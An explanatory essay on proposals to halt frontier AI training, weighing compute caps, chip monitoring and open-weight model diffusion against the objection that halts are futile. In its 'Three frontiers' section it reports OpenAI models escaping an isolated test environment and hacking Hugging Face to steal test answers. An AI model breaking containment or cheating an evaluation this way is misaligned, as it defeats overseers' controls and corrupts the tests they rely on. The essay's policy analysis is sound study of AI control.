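# Stopping the AI frontier versus stopping the spread of existing capabilities

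## Training a model, running it and copying it

A halt to frontier AI development would be an enforced stop to the training of more capable general-purpose AI until governments judged it safe to resume. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. Campaigners and researchers have proposed such halts since 2023, mostly because they fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control. Critics often object that no halt could work, because AI models are software that is easy to copy, and a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year. Advocates reply that a halt only has to prevent the training of more dangerous models, not recall those already in circulation. They argue that this training takes large numbers of scarce chips, which governments can trace.

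Much of this dispute turns on how a model comes into being, and on how little it takes to copy and run one afterwards.

### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. Developers then feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and adjusts the weight in that direction. It repeats this many times with more text. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes one such training run over about 12.5 trillion tokens, during which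 the developers increased the number of datasets from 19 to 57.

This first phase is called pre-training. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers then do post-training, which is further training of a model that already works. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of post-training. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. "Training" covers both phases and any other computation that sets or changes the weights.

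Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that advocates a halt, emphasise this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that engineers cannot set a model's goals directly. Developers train a model and then test it to find out how it behaves.

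### Counting the computation

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and only those weights count towards the total.

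Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, makes a convenient example. According to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), it has 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. So:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for such comparisons, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, though developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, pre-training Kimi K2 would take one H100 about 87,000 days, or a thousand H100s about three months. Sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues priced at about $500,000 in 2025, would take nearly fifteen years.

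Different clusters use different chips, so analysts convert their computing speed into H100-equivalents. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to pre-train A.X K2, another recent language model, on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so that cluster is roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents.

Runs of this size are well below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal mentions an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a figure of 10,000 or 100,000 chips for a frontier model. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the leading companies rarely publish what their runs use.

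### Copying the weights and running them

Training produces a file of weights. The file can be copied exactly, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The company's *Kimi K3* model card describes them as four-bit numbers, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. That is somewhat larger than the roughly 1 terabyte Barnett gives for the top open models. A one-gigabit internet line could carry the file in about three and a half hours.

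Developers also accumulate copies of a model before releasing it. Barnett points out that they train a frontier model as many simultaneous instances on different chips and save checkpoints along the way. Even if a company erased every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government, because verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. For Barnett, this is a main reason why restraint has to come before a dangerous model exists.

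Running a trained model without changing its weights is called inference. It takes very little computation, about two FLOP per active weight for each token. Memory is the tighter limit, because the graphics processing units (GPUs) running the model have to hold all of its weights. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 needs at least twenty of them, though nine B200 GPUs might be enough. Barnett writes that running a model takes "only a few GPUs", which is a little low for the largest open models, but the number is still small. Either way, training a model takes hundreds or thousands of times as many chips as running it.

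A handful of chips can run one copy of a model for a limited number of users, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes data centres full of them. Not everyone who can download a model can run it at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, notes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards basically cannot hold Kimi K3's successor. A small company can run the model on a rented server.

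Barnett also cautions that the sharp distinction between training and inference is specific to current methods. Developers already get better answers from a trained model by letting it compute for longer. If this produced dangerous abilities, monitoring training alone would not be enough.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), published the day after K3's release, reports that the licence lets users modify and fine-tune the model. A month later an outside firm, Applied Compute, was offering this as a service. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the firm used K3 as the base for a coding agent, and says that full fine-tuning at this scale required rebuilding parts of the training system. Further training costs far less than training a new model, but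 a model with nearly three trillion weights is still too large for a hobbyist to fine-tune in this way.

### Three frontiers

"The frontier" can refer to three different groups of models, and a halt bears on each of them differently.

The internal frontier consists of models that companies have trained and kept to themselves. Outsiders rarely learn even their names. The public learned of one in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to steal the answers to a test. One of the two was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI called an internal-only research prototype, never intended for release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as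 saying that it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

Models on the publicly available frontier, which in December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, run on their owners' servers. Customers send them requests but never hold the weights, so an owner can withdraw a model. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, then restored it.

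No one can do that on the open-weight frontier, which consists of models whose weights anyone can download. The leading example is Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release on Hugging Face on 5 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The blog reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot chose these comparisons itself. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by the outcomes of real users' sessions, 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. The open-weight frontier usually trails the publicly available one by months rather than years, though the size of the gap depends on who measures it.

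A dangerous new model would most likely exist inside the company that built it before it was released. A rule against releasing the model would still let the company run it, so advocates of a halt want to regulate training as well as release.

### Who wants a halt, and why

The main motive is fear of losing control to superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies say they intend to build it. MIRI's argument is roughly that present training methods do not let developers choose a model's goals, so a very capable model may well end up pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a failure known as misalignment. In MIRI's view, people could not correct such a model if it were also better than them at planning, persuasion and engineering. It might disempower or kill them, on purpose or as a side effect,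 and they would have no chance to try again.

Misuse is a secondary concern for Scher and colleagues, who write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". They also worry about cyberattacks, new biological weapons and AI-run police states, and think a halt would help with all of these, but that humanity could probably survive them. This ordering shapes the whole proposal, because a takeover would come from models that nobody has trained yet, while criminals can already download K3.1 Pro.

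Experts disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower. The MIRI authors answer that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone. This is a fair point about risk tolerance, but it does little to persuade someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand.

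### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The first widely noticed proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted developers to use the pause to make existing systems safer and more reliable, and did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4.

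Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little. A week later, in a *TIME* magazine reply titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for closing the large computer clusters on which companies refine the most powerful AIs, and for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. The ceiling would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. Much of the later policy work on halts develops the idea of such a ceiling. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for instance, proposed that no one train a general system with more than 10²⁵ FLOP unless its safety could be guaranteed, but exempted narrow systems such as cancer-detection software.

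In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a broader appeal, with no technical threshold. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The first signatories were politically varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among them. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

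The MIRI draft of November 2025 proposes enforcing a prohibition by treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the FLOP in any single training run, located and monitored chips, and restricted research that would undermine the cap. People could keep using current AI. Scher and colleagues insist on a treaty because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They concede that the political will for a treaty does not exist.

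By 2026 some of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the text and gives the number of signatories as 1,224, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its training.

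The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress across the frontier, in case the world needs them. This was a much smaller request than a halt, and Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger by presenting AI as a promising technology that needs some care, when he regards it as a threat to everyone's life. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have lost the signatures that made it matter. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), which called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

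Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, but it can involve some of the same measures as a halt. The simplest option that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) list in *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. They suggest the government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference.

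## Two aims: stopping the frontier and stopping the spread

Critics argue that pacing, like a halt, is futile. The cost of developing a given capability keeps falling, and eventually some company will publish the weights of a comparable model or someone will steal them. They conclude that restrictions will eventually fail, and until then will hold back only those who comply.

The premises of this argument are mostly true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what a government wanted to restrict. If it wanted to keep an ability away from criminals, every cheap copy is a failure. But if it wanted to stop anyone from building a model more capable than the best existing one, the number of copies of existing models would not matter, provided nobody could turn one of them into something more dangerous.

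### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls these two aims a frontier target and a fixed-capability target. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any given time, while a fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A regulator with a frontier target can concentrate on the few largest projects, which use the most compute. One with a fixed-capability target has to watch more people every year, because the cost of reaching a level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it.

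Toner illustrates the difficulty of stopping the spread with a hypothetical in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the level of enrichment required, keep dropping. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants and large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. AI does develop this way, although nuclear technology did not. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster runs on a gaming chip in a laptop.

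Toner is criticising a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep terrorists from getting AI they could misuse by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks that doing this indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She would rather use the delay before an ability spreads (an "adaptation buffer") to prepare defences. But she writes that her argument "does not apply to anything related to frontier targets" and is not about AI takeover.

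Export controls on chips are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can assemble a frontier cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips. Toner makes the same distinction for controls in chip firmware. She doubts they would stop terrorists but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement. This doesn't mean she advocates a halt. She exempts frontier targets from one objection, but a halt could still be a bad idea for other reasons.

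Advocates of restriction are partly to blame for the confusion between the two aims. Toner has found that people who argue for nonproliferation because of misuse often say when pressed that they are at least as worried about takeover, and want only a delay of a year or two. She suspects they think hackers and bioterrorists sound more respectable than rogue superintelligence. Their listeners then hear a demand for permanent control of everybody's computers. The MIRI researchers avoid this confusion by saying openly that takeover is their main concern. A politician who defends a halt mainly by pointing to AI-written malware adds to it, because the malware comes from models that a halt would leave in circulation.

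### Falling costs and larger budgets

Leading companies need not lose their lead when abilities get cheaper this quickly, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They define compute efficiency as the relationship between what a developer spends on training compute and how well the resulting model performs. It depends on chips, which determine how many operations a dollar buys, and on algorithms, which determine how much performance those operations produce. Both have improved fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

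Any such improvement has two effects. It lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more organisations can reach that level (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, so an organisation that could already afford the best model can now afford a better one (the performance effect).

Suppose training efficiency triples every year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $333 million next year and about $4 million in five years, when hundreds of organisations could afford it. But a company that still had $1 billion to spend in five years could do a training run that would cost $243 billion at today's efficiency. The smaller organisations would have caught up with where the company is today, but it would still be as far ahead of them in computing terms.

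Pilz and colleagues apply this to three groups: large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and individuals or academics with little compute. A new ability appears first among the large investors, then among the secondary actors, and finally among individuals and academics. The model assumes that each group's budget stays constant, that all three get the same efficiency gains, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that all three assumptions are false. Large investors widen the gap by increasing their spending faster than everyone else and keeping some of their methods secret. Releasing a model's weights narrows the gap, because people who could never have afforded to train the model can then use it.

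Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training budgets may have grown at a different rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows both effects. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, a score of 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. It estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one eleventh of its admittedly speculative estimate for GPT-5. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, came within about two points of it with a fiftieth of the training compute. Meanwhile, OpenAI had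 reached 158 with GPT-5.5 by April 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier as a whole has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year for frontier models.

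One complication in the theory matters a great deal for a halt: performance can reach a ceiling, where further gains are no longer useful or no longer possible. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and nobody gained much from improving it further. Leaders who have reached the ceiling get little out of greater efficiency, while everyone else still benefits from the access effect and gradually catches up.

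A halt would stop the leading developers at a certain level of capability, but as efficiency improved, more and more organisations would become able to reach that level and then pass it. On its first day, a halt has to restrain only the handful of companies that could train something better than Claude Fable 5.2. If efficiency kept tripling, a decade later it would have to restrain almost anyone with a few machines, and inspectors would have to search very widely to enforce it. A halt therefore starts as a frontier target and slowly becomes a fixed-capability target, so Toner's exemption protects it much less in its tenth year than in its first.

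Pilz and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. Even if the leading developers recognised that a model was uncontrollable and declined to deploy it, falling costs would spread the ability to build such a model until someone deployed one. They also point out that defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and that a ceiling shrinks this advantage, though defenders could still run more copies. They conclude that governments may need to prepare ways to restrict intolerably dangerous models, including moratoria on specific areas of research. Halt advocates respond in roughly the same way, and the MIRI draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient in order to slow the access effect itself.

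### How far behind the open models are

The futility objection relies on abilities spreading quickly, and they do. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day in that period, its analysts took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model can pass it while probably still being somewhat worse. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure, since the average gap was 8 points on the index and a frontier rising 14 points a year covers that in about seven months.

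Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method, counting the days from when a public proprietary model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Each model then falls further behind until the next open release, so the lag is longer on an ordinary day than on release day.

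Other estimates cover particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry gives a later figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which promotes open models, looks at how long a task a model can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

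| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the public frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
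| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The real lag is probably towards the upper end of this range, or beyond it. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. These estimates also measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public. A company may have had the same ability in-house for months by then, so open models trail the internal frontier by more than they trail the public one.

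It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average was three months for 2023 to October 2025 and slightly longer in early 2026. On hacking, AISI found that the gap had shrunk to between four and seven months, from between six and ten through most of 2025. Its longest test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. But in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and its researchers declined to predict whether open models would match them. Soon afterwards, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

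Models that run on consumer hardware lag further. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, with the caveat that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes running models at home for two years on a pair of used GPUs that cost £1,500. In October 2026, the best model that ran on them at a decent speed was stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and could do perhaps 70% of the tasks that Hegghammer gives to AI agents. This is one academic's impression, but it is consistent with a practical lag of well over a year. Hegghammer puts the cost of hardware for the largest open models at £30,000 to £40,000, which looks low for Kimi K3, since enough H100s to hold it would cost more than ten times as much.

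All these figures measure how soon people can run a model with a given ability, not how soon they can train one. Hegghammer can run a good model at home because Alibaba, a very large company, trained it and gave it away. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon are also companies, not hobbyists. If governments stopped such companies from training better models, free models would stop improving too, except for what people could get out of existing ones with little compute. Critics who cite the four-month lag as proof that a halt is hopeless are assuming that open-weight developers would keep training through it.

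### Cases that are hard to classify

In principle, an event either creates a more capable model or gives more people access to an existing capability, but real events do not always fit into one category.

Suppose that someone had stolen OpenAI's internal prototype before the company encrypted it. The theft would have spread an existing capability to unknown people without creating a new one, so a ban on further training would do nothing about it. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to intervene if only a small group had the weights, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. When halt advocates say that existing models are safe enough to leave alone, they therefore have to include the most advanced internal models, because one successful theft could put any of them into circulation. Outsiders have little way of checking whether those models are safe enough.

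Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model seldom outperforms the larger one, so distillation too mostly spreads existing capabilities. But it makes a model's training compute a less reliable guide to what the model can do. Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly on the predictions of a bigger model, and Gemma's compute figure leaves out the compute used for the bigger one. A regulator who judged models by their own training compute would therefore underestimate Gemma. A halt at the frontier would still limit distillation, because developers would have no better models to distill from than today's. Distillation may also transfer some skills much less readily than others. The Decoder has suggested that it may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models by so much at exploiting security flaws.

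Further training of a released model can count as advancing the frontier or as spreading existing capabilities. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying "every gain comes from post-training". The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

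GLM-5.3 moved the open-weight frontier in hacking but not the public frontier, so in December 2026 it counts as spread. The same technique applied to a stronger base model might produce the most capable model in the world, which a halt is supposed to prevent. A cap therefore has to count the compute used to train the base model as well as any added later. Otherwise a developer could pass the frontier through a series of modest, legal steps.

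The most politically awkward case is a company behind the frontier. Raschka's index puts Amazon's Ergo at the level Claude Fable 5 reached in June. If a halt began now and Amazon wanted to train a successor as good as Fable 5.2, a rule against exceeding the best existing model would allow it, because the frontier would not advance. A compute cap of the kind MIRI proposes would forbid the training run if it was large enough, however capable the resulting model was likely to be.

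The cap is cruder but easier to defend. Nobody knows what capabilities a model will have before training it, as Barnett points out, so a developer who aims to match the frontier may overshoot it. Each new company at the frontier could also pass it if enforcement lapsed. But the cap freezes everyone's position, which favors the leaders. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American closed one, so China would have an obvious reason to ask for time to catch up first.

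### Five premises

Halt advocates reply to the futility objection that a ban on training has a frontier target, so the spread of existing models does not refute it. Barnett's plan for restraint, which follows the MIRI draft and would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, is a useful guide to what this reply takes for granted. Written out as an argument, the reply has five premises:

1. Existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.
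2. Training more dangerous ones takes large-scale compute.
3. Governments can find that compute and verify how its owners use it.
4. They can keep the limit effective as methods improve.
5. Nobody can cheaply turn an existing model into a dangerous one.

If all five premises are true, governments can prevent the creation of more dangerous models without recalling any files. They might still decide not to. The premises concern whether a halt would work, not whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks or whether rival governments would ever agree to it.

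Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, for any model that can cause a catastrophe directly, can substantially help to build another that can, or could be modified to do either. This definition makes the last premise part of the first, but it is better to treat them separately because they require different evidence. Testers can find out what a model does now, but it is much harder to establish what somebody else might later modify it to do.

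Barnett asserts, without much argument, that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. But if one of them is, the authorities would have to control inference as well as training. That would mean consolidating and monitoring even small clusters, since a few GPUs can run a frontier model. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model if its weights were public.

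How much this weakens the case for a halt depends on the kind of danger. A model that could help terrorists make a pathogen would be a terrible problem that a halt would not solve, but it would be no reason to allow the training of something worse. A model that could do AI research on its own would threaten the halt itself. Its users could run it to find more efficient training methods without breaking any rule about training, until the cap no longer prevented much.

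The claim that dangerous models need a lot of compute is false for some narrow systems. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year, and that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. No plausible compute cap would cover such tools. Advocates who worry mainly about AI takeover can accept this, because they need the premise only for general-purpose AI. A radically more efficient way of training general models would be a more serious problem for them. Barnett calls this speculative, but warns that it could make the whole approach obsolete. Governments would then have to control research directly or defend against its results.

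Chips make a halt feasible. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives governments significant leverage. Two problems could weaken that leverage. If monitoring were easy to fool, rivals could fall back on switching chips off and letting each other's inspectors confirm it. The halt would survive, but people would lose the use of existing AI and be much less willing to tolerate the halt. If large numbers of chips were hidden, there would be no such fallback. Finding 95% of the world's chips would not help if the other 5% were enough for a dangerous training run.

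Better methods make every hidden chip more useful, which is why Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to limit how long restraint can last. Algorithmic research is also much harder to monitor or prevent than chip use. If efficiency tripled each year, a hidden cluster a hundred times too small for a dangerous run would be large enough in a little over four years. So if the limit on computing power cannot keep pace with better methods, a halt will eventually end, whether or not anyone has learned to build superintelligence safely. A four-year delay might still be worthwhile, especially for people who expect superintelligence within two years, but it falls short of a halt that lasts until it is safe to resume.

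Halt advocates can do least to save the premise about modifying existing models. If a small amount of further training, or clever software around the model, could make Kimi K3.1 Pro catastrophically dangerous, the model would already be on thousands of disks, and the remaining step would need so little compute that only surveillance of small clusters could prevent it. The halt would then have become a fixed-capability policy, with all the defects that Toner describes.

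Some of these failures would be easier to repair than others. Barnett rates the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. He rates algorithmic progress and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Any of these failures may go too far without warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development on its own. Barnett therefore advises tracking chips now, before anyone has decided whether a halt is necessary.

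## Compute caps and why they would have to fall

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is much stricter than a ban on training anything better than today's best models, which is how people often describe a halt. Its main compute cap is below what leading developers were already using in 2025, and it would probably have to fall further as training methods improved.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

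Article IV of the draft bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans putting more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that existed when the agreement took effect. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval beforehand, while smaller runs need neither approval nor a report.

To get a training run approved, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and agree in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above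 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training many existing models again would break these rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the same as Kimi K2. They put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and think that 50 to 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap is therefore at most about a hundredth of the compute that leading companies now use for their largest runs. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one above the cap.

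Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before the model is trained, so they limit computation instead. They want a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. They also expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect, so that a 10²⁴ FLOP model trained under the treaty would be better, perhaps much better, than one from 2025. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to meet the agreed limits.

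At first, the best models anyone could legally use would be ones trained before the cap took effect. Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 64 times the cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would take just under four years before a developer could train a model as good as GPT-5 within the cap. New models could then start to overtake the old ones.

The limit on further training would be harder to enforce than the main one. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which implies about ten weeks for 10²³. The draft also applies the limit to each run rather than to the total across runs, so inspectors could stop a series of slightly smaller runs only by refusing approval.

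### Higher and lower caps

Some laws already contain compute thresholds, but these trigger duties, not bans. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded. They find that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. One is a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

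*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same main cap as MIRI, 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ upwards. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) defends this level on the grounds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less, and would let one international institution work above the cap. Unlike MIRI's treaty, Miotti's would ban the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. This difference matters a great deal for the futility objection. In 2023 the ban would have affected only a few models, but today it would oblige governments to recall Kimi K2 and dozens of others from everyone who has downloaded them, the impossible task that halt advocates say they can avoid.

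At the other extreme, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants to cap a finished system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s.

| Proposal | Oversight begins at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Bilge | 10²³ (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
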